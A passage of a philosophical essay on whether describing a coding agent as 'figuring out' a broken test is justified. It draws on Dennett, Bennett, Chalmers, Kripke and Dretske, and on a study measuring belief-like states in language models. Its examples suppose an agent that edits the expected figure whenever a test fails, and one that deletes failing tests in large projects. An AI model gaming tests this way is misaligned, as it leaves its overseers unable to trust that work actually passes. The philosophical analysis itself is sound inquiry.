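It is a bigger problem for the general verbs. We put *d* and *w* together in line 3 because someone who detects that a test is out of date, and wants the tests to fit the rules, has a reason to repair it. For one fault, we can state this as a causal tendency. For "decide" in general, we need something like "if someone wants *p*, and believes that doing *a* will bring about *p*, they tend to do *a*". This only works if the belief and the desire concern the same *p*, and sharing a content is not a causal relation. McCarthy disagreed with a later paper in which Davidson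 argued that we could not define an artificial man's mental states physically even if we knew how it was built. But McCarthy's own definition uses "consistent" and "rational" without showing how to restate them in causal terms.

Our definition doesn't explain the "that" clause in "detecting that the test is out of date". The whole phrase serves only as a name for the state, which we could have called *d* instead. We can't write a separate definition for every possible belief, because there are too many. Lewis suggests that there is only one state of belief, which relates people to propositions much as temperature relates objects to numbers. Our list would then begin "for every proposition *p*". But thermometers and a theory of heat explain why an object gets one number rather than another, and we need something similar to explain why the agent's state goes with the proposition that the test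 is out of date rather than the proposition that the oldest file in the project is. *Lewis on Intentionality* (Stalnaker, 2004) describes Lewis's approach, in which the correct interpretation of someone's whole theory of the world is, roughly, the permitted one that comes closest to making the theory true. This is no longer a list of causes and effects. Theories that try to explain content by causes alone are a separate matter.

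### "It only predicts the next token"

People often say that a language model only predicts the next token, and conclude that we don't need mental descriptions to explain what it does. Grzankowski and colleagues set two requirements for arguments of this kind. The non-mental explanation must be incompatible with the mental one, and it must be the better explanation.

The first requirement is hard to meet. We can explain why someone took an umbrella by their beliefs or by events in their nervous system, and few people think the second explanation shows the first to be false. Some philosophers worry that if the physical causes are sufficient, they leave no role for mental causes. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that many people would sooner accept that an action has more than one sufficient cause than deny that wanting something ever makes us reach for it. Lewis has a simpler answer. If *d*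 is the state that fills a certain causal role, and that state is a pattern of activity, then the two explanations describe the same cause. In the same way, learning that Plum fired the shots doesn't conflict with the detective's claim that X did.

Explaining a model's behaviour by its training doesn't rule out explaining it by inner states either. As Grzankowski and colleagues point out, predicting the next token across a vast body of text includes many different tasks, such as arithmetic (continuing "2 + 2 =") and logic (continuing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is"). A model may fail to learn either, and we can't tell from the training objective whether it has learned them. But they accept that training sometimes does provide a rival explanation. If a model describes conscious experiences, a plausibly complete explanation is that its training texts were full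 of such descriptions.

As for the second requirement, simplicity only decides between explanations that are otherwise equally good. The usual argument for leaving out mental states is that the explanation is then simpler, but "it predicts the next token" fits whatever the agent does, so it isn't equally good. McCarthy had made a related point about programs whose complete code we have. In principle we could calculate everything such a program will do, but in practice we often can't observe its current state, a simulation may be far too slow, and no finite number of simulations yields a general statement about how it behaves.

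The engineer should worry more about a rival explanation like "the agent changes the expected figure whenever a test fails". That does compete with "it figured out that the test was broken", because an agent that works this way has no state that fits the first line of our list. It is also simpler, and it predicts that the agent will change the expected figure even when the test is right. The engineer can check this by putting the old tax rate into the program, correcting the test, and seeing whether the agent changes the program or the test.

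## Is it enough that treating a system as having beliefs and aims predicts what it does?

Engineers say that an agent "figured out" a fault because it helps them predict what the agent will do. If the agent has figured out that the test is out of date, it will probably change the number 107 and leave the tax code alone. Few engineers list causes and effects, or look inside the network, before describing an agent this way. Someone who has given up on defining the mental verbs might argue that engineers need no justification beyond the predictions.

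### Three ways to predict a chess program

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, asked how someone playing against a chess computer could predict its moves. One way, which he called the physical stance, is to start from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. This is possible in principle, but it would take an enormous amount of work. In practice we use it mainly for breakdowns, as when we predict that nothing will happen because the machine isn't plugged in. Another way, the design stance, is to work out from the program what the machine should do, assuming that nothing breaks. In the same way, we can predict that a typewriter's bell will ring near the margin, whatever the bell is made of.

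Dennett thought the best chess computers were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the program. An opponent could do better by asking which move would be most rational, given the goals of chess and the information the computer had. He called this the intentional stance. It assumes that the machine works as designed and that the design is good. Its predictions fail if we misjudge the machine's goals or information, if several moves are equally good, or if the design has a weakness.

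We can take all three stances towards the coding agent. Nobody could usefully predict its edit by tracing currents through the chips. The design stance works well for the ordinary software around the model, but we can't use it to predict which edit the model will output. It is much easier to suppose that the agent has the information that the rate is now 8 per cent and aims to make the tests agree with the rules, and then ask what it would be sensible for it to do.

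Predicting a system's behaviour this way doesn't translate the mental verbs into behavioural terms, because the person making the prediction still uses them. Dennett said that switching to "information" and "goals" makes no difference. Someone who owns an encyclopaedia in a language he can't read possesses its information in a sense, but he can't use it to choose a chess move. A chess computer has to possess information in a way that lets it use that information, which is much the same as believing it. Dennett was willing to call the computer's states beliefs, "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots", because the choice of term doesn't change the predictions. An engineer who replaces "the agent believes that the rate has changed" with "the agent has the information that the rate has changed" is therefore still taking the intentional stance.

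Dennett also accepted Geach's point that we have to ascribe beliefs and desires together, but he thought we could still begin ascribing them if we had some independent reason to expect sensible behaviour. With creatures on a distant planet, we could assume that natural selection had made most of their responses appropriate to their needs, and look for beliefs and desires that fit. With a coding agent, training might give us such a reason if it rewarded correct repairs. If it rewarded the agent merely for passing tests, we would be wrong to start by assuming that the agent aims at correct repairs.

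### The program that gets its queen out early

Dennett later reported a chess program designer's remark about a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing the queen around the board. But no part of the rival program represented anything like "I should get my queen out early".

In *Inexplicit Information* (1986), the philosopher Robert Cummins describes several ways a chess program could come to bring its queen out too early. The program might evaluate moves by its lower-ranked pieces first, and evaluate queen moves only if none of those scored well. If the scoring favoured aggressive moves, few moves at the start of a game would score well, and the program would move its queen too soon. Or it might have poor tactics for controlling the centre, which good opponents could exploit until only the queen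 could protect its knights. Cummins remarks that, in this second case, getting the queen out would really be the opponent's goal.

In another version, the program contains the instruction to bring the queen out early in the game. Even then, Cummins denies that the program believes it should do so. It carries out the instruction without representing it, much as a rubber band stretches when pulled. It does represent where the pieces stand, because it can use that information to work out a move. For belief, Cummins requires a representation that the system can use as a premise in reasoning and assess against evidence.

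Dennett could reply that the designer was predicting what the program would do, not claiming anything about how it worked. But how it works affects how far the prediction extends. If the queen comes out early because of poor tactics, it will stay at home against a weak opponent, but if it comes out because of an instruction, it will come out anyway. Similarly, a reviewer might say that the coding agent "thinks it should run the tests first". If that habit comes from a line in the prompt, deleting the line may end it, but if it comes from training, it will probably continue. Saying that a description predicts well is therefore incomplete until we say which cases it covers, and untried cases are often the ones that matter for safety.

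### Patterns and centres of gravity

Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) uses a picture to explain what the designer's remark describes if nothing in the program corresponds to the belief. The picture is made of 900 dots, with squares of black dots alternating with squares of white ones, and Dennett made several copies with different amounts of random noise. Sending someone a copy dot by dot takes 900 bits, one per dot. By Dennett's definition, a copy contains a pattern if a description shorter than 900 bits would let the receiver reproduce it exactly.

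If the noise has changed one dot in a hundred, we can send the rule for the squares and the positions of the nine wrong dots. Ten bits are enough to pick out one dot among 900 (2¹⁰ = 1,024), so the nine positions take about 90 bits. But if every dot is as likely to be black as white, we can't expect any description to be shorter than the full list.

On this view, ascribing beliefs to an agent gives a short description of much of its behaviour, with some errors. Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity. Nobody will find a chair's centre of gravity by taking the chair apart, but it helps us predict when the chair will tip over. He contrasted this with his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he had ever lost. This point is just as well defined, but he doubted it had any scientific value.

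Dennett's comparison of beliefs to centres of gravity is a good reason to think that a belief can be real without being a part of the machine. It is less helpful to someone who wants to paraphrase talk of beliefs in behavioural terms. We can calculate a centre of gravity from masses and positions without using the words "centre of gravity", but Dennett doesn't offer a formula for working out beliefs from behaviour.

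### When one mechanism covers the same cases

We can also predict what McCarthy's thermostat does by treating it as having beliefs and aims, which may suggest that prediction is too weak a standard. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett grants that we can describe a thermostat this way, but points out that we can also just say that its switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70. This describes exactly the same behaviour without mentioning a goal. Bennett argues that in such a case we should reject the mental explanation as false.

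Bennett's condition is that a mental explanation is legitimate only if it unites a class of behaviour that no single mechanistic generalisation covers. An animal looking for food may run, dig, climb or keep still, in response to various sights, smells and sounds. These inputs are alike only in being evidence that some movement will lead to food. If we describe the animal by what it wants and thinks, we can predict that "it will go after that rabbit somehow", which we couldn't get from the chemistry of any one movement. By contrast, we might discover that one simple mechanism links the position of a fly to the movement of a chameleon's tongue. Many people would then say, "Oh, so that's all it was!" Bennett takes this reaction as evidence that his condition is part of how we ordinarily use words like "want".

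The condition is a matter of degree, and it depends on whether a single mechanism exists, not on whether anyone knows about it. So an engineer who finds such a mechanism learns that the mental explanation was wrong all along.

Chisholm's cash register clearly fails, because one adding mechanism covers everything it does.

The chess program is harder to judge. The positions in which it wins a piece have no arrangement in common, and the winning moves differ, which favours saying that it tries to win. But "it searches ahead and plays the move with the highest score" covers every move it makes. Bennett would count this as one mechanism only if the positions shared some feature apart from what they are evidence for, and they don't seem to. Still, someone who finds the search procedure unifying enough can fairly call this one of the intermediate cases Bennett describes as "permissible but not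 very good".

The designer's remark about the queen does worse. If a single instruction brings the queen out, that instruction is enough to explain the early queen moves. If the moves are a side effect of something else, the program isn't doing what it "thinks" will get the queen out. One could test the remark by blocking the queen's path and seeing whether the program clears it.

For a language model, "it predicts the next token" is not the kind of rival explanation Bennett means, because it covers every output and not just the repairs. The evidence that a test is out of date could be a failed comparison, a colleague's comment or an email in French from the accountant, which needn't share a single word. An agent that makes the right repair in response to any of them probably meets Bennett's condition. An agent that changes the expected figure after every failure does not, because that one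 rule covers all its repairs.

Bennett's condition may be too easy to satisfy. A lookup table meets it unless we put more weight on Bennett's demand that the system act *because* of what it thinks. The table has a separate entry for each prompt, so no single entry covers all the repairs, and the general rule "find the prompt and print the reply" covers far more than the repairs.

### Is a well-predicted system a believer?

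In 1971, Dennett said that his definition of an intentional system did not imply that such systems really have beliefs and desires. He went further in 1981, in a passage that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote, by calling any system that the intentional stance predicts well "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". This is interpretivism, the view that to have a belief or desire is to be well explained and predicted by being credited with it. (Many philosophers call it interpretationism.)

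In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) apply interpretivism to language models. They first defend the rival idea that a model is a cultural technology like a library or a photocopier, which passes on what people wrote. Even new sentences can get their meaning from what people wrote. A simple program that swaps names in existing sentences might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This sentence is false and may never have occurred to anyone, but it means something because people gave its parts and structure a meaning.

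Invented names pose a harder problem for this idea. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, make up an unrelated name and state true facts about the person under that name. It described "Marion Starlight", who took part in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, although presumably nobody had used it for him before. A simple explanation is that the model intended the name to stand for Robespierre. This explanation also predicts how the model would answer further questions about Starlight.

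On this view, a hypothesis explains a system's behaviour well, roughly, if it is sufficiently simpler than its rivals and predicts accurately across a wide enough range of actual and possible circumstances. Gravity explains an apple's fall better than a desire to reach the ground does, because it is at least as simple and predicts more. But when someone buys a cup of coffee, their desire for coffee is a better explanation than one in terms of their cells, which would be far more complicated and not accurate enough to make up for it.

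They haven't shown how reliably models perform such tasks, and they admit that no theory of belief is generally accepted. So they claim only that anyone who gives interpretivism some credence should become more confident that models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They add that rabbits and perhaps fish have these states too, and that settling whether models do would take a careful study of many kinds of behaviour.

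Goldstein and Levinstein are also cautious. They consider both whether models have inner representations and whether they are disposed to act on beliefs and desires. The second question depends on whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals. They find the behaviour of models in games suggestive but "not decisive". Critics often cite instability as an objection to talk of AI minds in general. Grzankowski and colleagues call this the robustness strategy, an attempt to show that the apparently intelligent behaviour doesn't generalise as it should.

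### Quasi-beliefs

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers says that a system has a *quasi-belief* that p if it is behaviourally interpretable as believing that p, according to an appropriate scheme of interpretation. He defines quasi-desires in the same way. An interpretivist would offer this definition as a theory of belief, but Chalmers uses it only to define a new term. He can therefore say that a model has quasi-beliefs and leave open whether it has beliefs.

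Chalmers's definition of "quasi-belief" still contains a mental word, since it uses the phrase "interpretable as believing that p". This isn't circular, because he is defining "quasi-belief" and we already understand "belief". In the same way, we can define a passable forgery as a piece of paper that shopkeepers would take for a ten-pound note. The definition doesn't imply that the paper is a ten-pound note, but nobody can apply it without knowing what ten-pound notes are.

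Chalmers's definition of quasi-belief works as long as he leaves the scheme of interpretation to our ordinary skill in understanding one another, but it then depends on intentional vocabulary. Removing that vocabulary would require listing the behaviour that makes a system interpretable as believing that p, and the behaviourists couldn't finish that list. An engineer who says "I only mean that the agent quasi-believed it" has therefore avoided a claim about machine minds, but has not restated the sentence in behavioural terms.

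Very simple systems can also have quasi-beliefs, which Chalmers himself calls "cheap". His example is a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the apartment, which we can interpret as believing that the apartment occupies a certain space and desiring to cover it. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, complains that even ELIZA, Weizenbaum's keyword program from the 1960s, could have a quasi-desire to know more about the person typing. This complaint is fair if we expect the term to mark what is special about language models. However, Chalmers could add Bennett's condition to his scheme, which would exclude ELIZA because a few keyword rules cover everything it does.

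Chalmers also has an answer to the robustness strategy. He allows that a model may behave too inconsistently on some subjects to have quasi-beliefs about them, but thinks that a consistent core is enough for us to ascribe many other quasi-beliefs to it. We can investigate whether there is such a core.

### One number behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single hidden number, which they read as a degree of belief, predicts how a model answers many different questions about the same case. They use an equation in place of the interpreter's judgement that Chalmers relies on.

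They used three kinds of case, with 500 of each. In the first, the model received a patient's details and had to consider whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. The second came from games of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. The third described a social science experiment, and the question was whether the average result would be higher in condition A than in condition B.

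For each case, the model received 16 questions in separate prompts. One asked for a probability between 0 and 1, and two asked for a choice among five grades or ranges of likelihood. The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these gave no criterion for when screening was worthwhile. Four gave a minimum probability for screening, four offered a bet, and four stated how much worse missing a case would be than screening someone needlessly.

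These versions are mathematically equivalent. Suppose a bet wins *r* points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise. If *p* is the probability of the disease, the bet is worth taking on average when *pr* − (1 − *p*) is at least 0, that is, when *p* is at least 1/(*r* + 1). A bet at 9 to 1 therefore has the same correct answer as an instruction to screen at 10 per cent or above.

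Let *z*, a number between 0 and 1, be the model's degree of belief in a given case. For each yes-or-no question *j*, the equation is:

logit Pr(yes to question *j*) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(*z*), with βⱼ > 0

Here logit(*p*) is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), which maps values between 0 and 1 onto an unbounded scale. Each question has its own αⱼ and βⱼ, which are the same for every case. Together they set a threshold, the value of *z* at which the model answers yes half the time. For example, if βⱼ is 2 and αⱼ is 2.77, the threshold is 0.2. The model would answer yes about 16 per cent of the time at *z* = 0.1 and about 94 per cent at *z* = 0.5. Smolin and Wilder use a similar equation for the graded answers, assuming that the reported probability varies around *z* itself.

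Without restrictions, finding such a number would mean nothing, because a single number can encode any behaviour. The digits of 0.1011001 could list a model's answers to seven questions, with 1 for yes. Smolin and Wilder prevent this in four ways. The slope βⱼ must be positive, so a higher *z* can never make "yes" less likely. The relation must be a straight line on the logit scale, so the digits of *z* can't encode separate answers. Given *z*, the 16 answers must be independent of each other, so *z* has to account for any dependence between them. They also tested the predictions on cases not used to fit the equation.

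They then inferred *z* for each new case from the three answers about probability and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the answers about probability. They measured accuracy partly by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. The most capable of the nine models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in their answers. Less capable models scored much lower. Their choices still tended to follow *z*, but the relation was weak and noisy.

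The comparison may even make some of the weaker models look better than they are, because Smolin and Wilder kept only cases in which a model answered all 16 questions in a readable format. Llama 3.1 70B did so in only 63 per cent of the Werewolf cases.

A harder test was to predict answers to kinds of question and case that had not been used to fit the equation. Smolin and Wilder used the threshold stated in the prompt instead of one fitted to past answers. The predictions remained accurate for the best models, accounting for roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation, but became considerably worse for the others. This is better evidence for ascribing a belief than the main result, because we expect someone's opinion about a patient to guide decisions they have never faced.

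Smolin and Wilder come closer than Dennett or Chalmers to a behavioural paraphrase. Their equation contains no mental words, and *z* summarises a model's dispositions to answer, not a part of its network. They partly avoid Geach's circle, because most of the prompts state the aim, for instance "screen if the probability is at least 10 per cent". We therefore learn less from the experiment about an agent whose aims we have to infer. To adapt it to the engineer's story, we could use separate copies of the run to ask the agent how probable it is that the test is out of date, whether it would bet on this, and whether it recommends an edit. If the answers rose together once the new tax rate was in the prompt, we would have good evidence that something like a belief had changed, though asking the questions might itself prompt the agent to work out that the test is out of date.

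Smolin and Wilder claim only that "belief" is a useful description for predicting capable models in settings like those they studied, which were single decisions about one unknown with two possible values. They say that future work should look at other tasks. A coding agent takes many steps and can affect what it learns next. Smolin and Wilder also don't try to settle whether belief requires a particular kind of inner state, and they say that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. They think we shouldn't assume that models form beliefs or respond to evidence in the way people do.

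### More than one interpretation may fit

If behaviour is our only evidence, several combinations of beliefs and aims may explain it equally well. Suppose one model gives a patient a 50 per cent chance of having the disease and tends to recommend screening above 20 per cent. Another gives the same patient an 80 per cent chance and has a threshold of 50 per cent. In both models the odds are four times the threshold odds, so with the same slope the equation makes them equally likely to recommend screening. If the second model's odds are also four times the first's for every other patient, we can't tell the two apart from any number of yes-or-no decisions, even though they differ in both how likely they take the disease to be and how likely it must be for them to favour screening.

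Smolin and Wilder remove this freedom by assuming that the probability a model reports equals *z* on average. This seems reasonable for the best models, because the reported probability alone gave over 90 per cent of the predictive power above chance that Smolin and Wilder got from all the other answers together. The thresholds fitted to these models were also close to the ones in the prompts. Weaker models often needed a higher *z* to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent instruction. Smolin and Wilder suggest that these weaker models have degrees of belief, but not necessarily in the form of probabilities.

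They also checked whether two hidden numbers would predict better than one, and found almost no difference. This counts against rival interpretations on which the model's answers reflect two separate opinions or attitudes. It does not show that the one number must be a belief about kidney disease rather than, say, about how unhealthy the patient is in general.

Bennett offers a rule for some of the remaining cases. When a monkey gives a warning cry, it may want the other monkeys to climb trees, or it may want them to believe that a leopard is near. We should accept the second, more sophisticated explanation only if it unites cases that the first one can't. For example, the monkey might sometimes give the cry when it can see that the others are already in the trees. Likewise, when the coding agent reports "all tests pass", the simpler explanation is that it sends a report whenever it finishes.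 We shouldn't say that it wants the user to believe the tests pass unless that explanation fails to cover what it does.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett accepts that two people could ascribe different beliefs to someone, and even make different predictions, without any deeper fact that makes one of them right. That may be tolerable for vague opinions, but it is less attractive for the claim that a system "decided to repair the test". An agent that only wanted to get rid of the error message would act differently in other situations, so the engineer has good reason to find out which aim the system has.

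### Which system holds the belief?

Predicting behaviour from beliefs also requires something that holds the beliefs, and with language models it is unclear what that is. Shanahan (2025) notes that chatbots can adopt an endless variety of personas with suitable prompting. Congdon argues that if we tell a model to act as a villain, its quasi-beliefs "invert instantly", and that we then have a prediction tied to one context, not a psychological state. He prefers to say that models "predict" and "steer". But a system that steers must steer towards something, so "steer" still implies an aim.

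One reply is to ascribe beliefs to each conversation rather than to the whole model. Chalmers ascribes quasi-beliefs to a conversation's thread, a series of processing steps, each of which inherits the record of the conversation so far. A reader commenting on the pauldfr Substack similarly suggests ascribing beliefs to individual agents, roughly one for each conversation, and thinks the puzzle about personas comes from looking for a single set of beliefs for the whole model. On either proposal, two conversations can have opposite quasi-beliefs without contradiction, just as two people can disagree. Congdon objects that an engineer could switch between two models at every token, and he expects the text would remain coherent, although he hasn't tried it. This would be a problem if a thread needed a single model, but Chalmers explicitly allows the model to change during a conversation.

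Smolin and Wilder show that we can partly measure whether a belief belongs to a model or to a single run of it. They gave two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, 30 cases of each kind. For each case, they had the model write five separate passages of reasoning, then asked it for a probability five times after each passage. About half of the variation in a model's answers to a single case came from which passage it was continuing. Answers given after one passage usually still predicted answers given after another, but less well than they predicted other answers given after the same passage. So a model's weights partly determine what it "believes" about a case, and the reasoning in a particular run changes it further.

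We could treat a model playing a villain in the same way, though the experiment didn't include this case. The model might say in character that a poison is harmless, then give the right warning once the user ends the game. "The character says that it's harmless" predicts the model's answers during the game, and "the model has the information that it's poisonous" predicts its answers afterwards. Both descriptions can be useful, as they are with an actor.

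In the engineer's story, knowledge of how sales tax works probably belongs to the model, since any run could use it. Only one run figured out that this shop's test is out of date. A second run started from the original message would have to read the tax rules again.

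## Can behaviour or causes settle what a system's states are about and what counts as a mistake?

"Figured out that the test was broken" implies that the test was broken, but an agent could also arrive at that belief when it is false. Suppose that in another run the tax rate is 8 per cent and the test correctly expects 108, but a fault in the shop's software makes it return 118. The agent changes the test to expect 118. We would naturally say that the agent mistakenly took the test to be out of date. But someone could object that it made no mistake, because its inner state means only that the two figures differ, which is true.

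Both descriptions fit the same prompts, outputs and inner causes. A paraphrase has to favour one of them to distinguish getting the matter right from getting it wrong. The functional definition of "detecting that the test is out of date" favoured neither, because the whole phrase was only a name for a state.

### An adding machine that may not be adding

Saul Kripke argued in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) that the same problem arises for a simple adding machine. He started with people. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains, he imagined a sceptic who asks what makes it the case that we have always used "plus" for addition. Perhaps we meant a different function, "quaddition":

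*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if *x* and *y* are both less than 57

*x* quus *y* = 5 otherwise

If we have never dealt with numbers as large as 57, everything we have done so far fits both functions. If we have, the sceptic can choose a larger number. The sceptic also assumes that we know every fact about our past behaviour and our minds, so the difficulty isn't a lack of evidence.

Feser (2012), in *kripke contra computationalism*, uses quaddition to set out Kripke's argument about machines. Suppose that a machine has received only small numbers so far, and that we now give it 68 and 57:

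| Input | Addition | Quaddition |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 30 | 50 | 50 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

If the machine prints 125, it may have added correctly, or it may be a quadding machine that has broken down. Likewise, an output of 5 could come from a working quadding machine or a broken adding machine. We can't settle which it is by saying that the machine would have printed 125 if it had been working properly, because what counts as working properly depends on which function it is supposed to compute.

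Quaddition is an invented function, but ordinary processors present a similar choice. A 32-bit register can hold whole numbers from 0 to 4,294,967,295. If a program adds 1 to the largest of these, the register typically goes back to 0. This 0 is a mistake in software that counts a shop's stock but correct in a data-scrambling routine written to rely on it, even though the processor does exactly the same thing in both cases.

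Kripke returned to the subject in a 1984 lecture. In *Kripke on Functionalism*, Burgess (2016) works from a transcript and takes the crucial point to be that "is malfunctioning" does not name a physical property. A machine malfunctions when it doesn't do what it is supposed to do, and we can't learn from physics what that is. "Is malfunctioning *considered as an implementation of program T*" arguably does name a physical property, but the same machine may work perfectly considered as an implementation of another program, and we can't tell from its physical properties which program to consider.

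Even a perfectly built machine would have this problem, because every real machine has limited memory. Burgess's example is "nultiplication", which gives the product of two numbers below some enormous N and zero otherwise. If N exceeds the number of particles in the visible universe, nobody will ever see a machine's outputs fit multiplication but not nultiplication, or vice versa.

The coding agent also has limits. Suppose it repairs out-of-date tests correctly in small projects, but deletes the failing test in projects too large for its prompt. We would call the deletions mistakes. A follower of Kripke's sceptic could say that the agent has been doing something else all along, repairing tests in small projects and deleting them in large ones, and that it has made no mistakes in doing so.

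### Reading the wiring

Several readers of Feser's post object, correctly, that anyone who understands a machine can inspect it and work out what it will do with inputs it has never received. A machine built to quadd would need some part that compares its inputs with 57, and an engineer could check for that part. The engineer could also inspect an adding machine with a worn gear and predict that it will print 5, but couldn't learn from the inspection that the gear ought to have another shape.

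The engineer also has to decide which voltage stands for 1 and which for 0, because nothing about the voltages favours either reading. Take a gate that outputs a high voltage only when both inputs are high. If high stands for 1 and low for 0, the gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it computes "and". If high stands for 0 and low for 1, it outputs 0 only when both inputs are 0, so it computes "or".

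Written instructions don't by themselves settle what a machine is doing, because they also have to be interpreted. Sprevak (2008), in *Kripke's paradox and the Church-Turing thesis*, discusses a reply to Kripke's sceptic on which people mean addition if they follow a procedure for adding, such as counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting the result. The sceptic then asks what makes it true that they were counting rather than "quounting". To quount a heap is to count it, unless it was formed by combining two heaps, one of which had 57 or more marbles, in which case the answer is 5. Similarly, a coding agent's prompt may include the instruction "Keep the tests in line with the tax rules". That string of characters affects the agent's outputs, but its effect doesn't yet tell us what the instruction requires.

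With a real calculator, we can ask the makers what they intended. Burgess thinks we tend to overlook the problem because we rarely deal with computers that, in Kripke's phrase, just fell from the sky. But the makers' answer depends on their intentions rather than on the machine's own behaviour or causes.

Stabler (1987) replied in *Kripke on functionalism and automata* that the standard account of what it takes for a physical system to compute a function needs only a minor amendment to escape Kripke's criticism without becoming circular. Any such amendment has to separate normal operation from breakdown without mentioning what the machine is supposed to compute. For a calculator, it could list the physical conditions that count as normal, such as a steady current and a temperature below 60 degrees. But if the machine adds below 60 degrees and quadds above, somebody could list the higher temperatures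 as normal instead. We would reject that list because we want the machine for adding.

Addition is also simpler than quaddition. Kripke rejected this answer because simplicity may help us choose between two hypotheses but doesn't explain what would make either of them true. Simplicity is more useful to an interpretivist, who holds that what makes an interpretation of a system correct is its being simple and accurate enough. That may well be the best reply to Kripke, but it explains content by good interpretation rather than by causes.

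Kripke's argument doesn't change our predictions, but it does show that "the agent made a mistake" adds something to a description of what the agent did and what caused it. That addition can be quite modest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a vigorous debate about whether meaning something by a word creates obligations to use it in certain ways, but nearly everyone accepts that meaningful words apply correctly to some things and incorrectly to others. A causal theory of the agent's states needs to supply only this weaker distinction.

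### When a state carries information

The American philosopher Fred Dretske offered a causal starting point in 1981. A thermometer's reading can carry the information that a room is at 20 degrees, because it depends reliably on the temperature. His definition uses probability. Leaving aside what the receiver already knows, a state *r* carries the information that *F* is the case if:

P(*F* | *r*) = 1, although P(*F*) is less than 1

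In words, *F* is certain given that *r* has occurred, and was not certain otherwise.

In this causal sense of "access", the coding agent accesses the information that the tax rate is 8 per cent if a state inside it carries that information and its output depends on that state. Engineers could test this without mentioning what the agent believes. They could give the agent many versions of the tax rules, find activity that follows the rate, and then interfere with that activity to see whether the agent's edit changes. The definition requires more than a command having opened the file, because it connects the agent's state with a fact. But if the file sometimes contains typing errors, the state carries information about the file and not about the tax.

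Information in this sense must be true, as must anything an agent has figured out. But a state carries too much information for us to tell from it what the agent has figured out. A state that occurs only when the rate in the file is 8 per cent also carries the information that the rate isn't 7 per cent, that it is even, and that the file isn't empty. If the agent uses the state only to choose the number 108, it has "accessed" all these facts equally, and we still can't tell which of them it has figured out.

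### Does the state mean "dog" or "dog or fox"?

Mistakes are harder to explain. Chisholm's Karl, who called a fox "Hund", caused trouble for definitions of what a word means, and the same trouble arises inside a machine. Suppose a classifier receives 2,000 photographs, of which 900 show dogs, 100 show foxes and 1,000 show cats. An inner state D leads it to output the label "dog". D occurs for all the dogs and also for 20 of the foxes, but for none of the cats:

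P(dog | D) = 900/920, or about 0.98

P(dog or fox | D) = 920/920 = 1

By Dretske's definition, D carries the information that the photograph shows a dog or a fox, but not that it shows a dog. If D means whatever information it carries, then it means "dog or fox", and the classifier was right about all 20 foxes. The same reasoning can explain away any error, because whatever causes a state can be included in its meaning. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because the unwanted meanings contain "or".

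Requiring only a 0.95 probability of a dog given D would let D mean "dog" and still sometimes be wrong, but "dog or fox" would also meet that threshold, with a higher probability. D would also stop meaning "dog" if somebody used the classifier on a wildlife reserve with many more foxes than dogs. If the photographs there showed 100 dogs, 900 foxes and no other animal that triggers D, and the classifier still mistook one fox in five for a dog, D would occur for 100 dogs and 180 foxes. The probability of a dog given D would fall to 100/280, or about 0.36, although nothing in the network had changed.

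Dretske's first answer was that a state gets its meaning during a period of learning, when a teacher corrects the learner's responses. If a fox triggers the state afterwards, that is a mistake. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that a fox would have triggered the state during learning too, if one had turned up, so even then the state depended on dogs or foxes. This objection is good if learning only strengthens a connection between dogs and the state, but weaker if the teacher would have corrected the response to the fox, although an answer that relies on correction no longer relies on information alone.

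It isn't clear what would count as a correct response from a language model. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* points out that a theory of content should explain how a state can be wrong "by its own lights", without an outside interpreter who marks it as wrong. If prediction is the only standard, a model can output a falsehood without making a mistake. For example, a good prediction of how a flat-earther's letter continues will include false statements about the earth.

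### Fodor's and Millikan's answers

Fodor's own theory, as Sprevak summarises it, explains the meaning of a word like "cow" by a one-way dependence between lawful connections. For the classifier, this would mean that foxes trigger D only because dogs do. If dogs didn't trigger it, foxes wouldn't either, but D could stop responding to foxes and still respond to dogs. D therefore means "dog", and it is a mistake when a fox triggers it.

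An engineer could try to check this by retraining the network. Training it to label foxes "fox" would probably break the connection between foxes and D and leave the one between dogs and D intact. It is less certain that breaking the connection with dogs would also break the one with foxes. If the engineer trained the network to give dogs a new label, many foxes would probably lose the label "dog" too, since they look similar. But the engineer could also train it to give dogs a new label and still call foxes "dog", and then the connection with foxes would outlast the one with dogs. Fodor needs a reason to ignore this kind of change, and the reason can't be that D is supposed to mean "dog".

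Sprevak raises the different worry that Fodor's theory needs a real property for every meaningful word. Being a dog is plausibly such a property, but it is harder to believe that a law of nature connects anything with being out of date, which depends on what the tax authorities have decided and what the shop wants its tests to check.

On theories like Ruth Millikan's, what a state represents depends on what it has the function of carrying information about, and it has that function because of its history. Suppose a kind of brain activity helped ancestral frogs survive by carrying information about flies. The same activity in a frog today then has the function of carrying information about flies. If a pellet sets it off, it fails to perform that function, and so it misrepresents the pellet as a fly.

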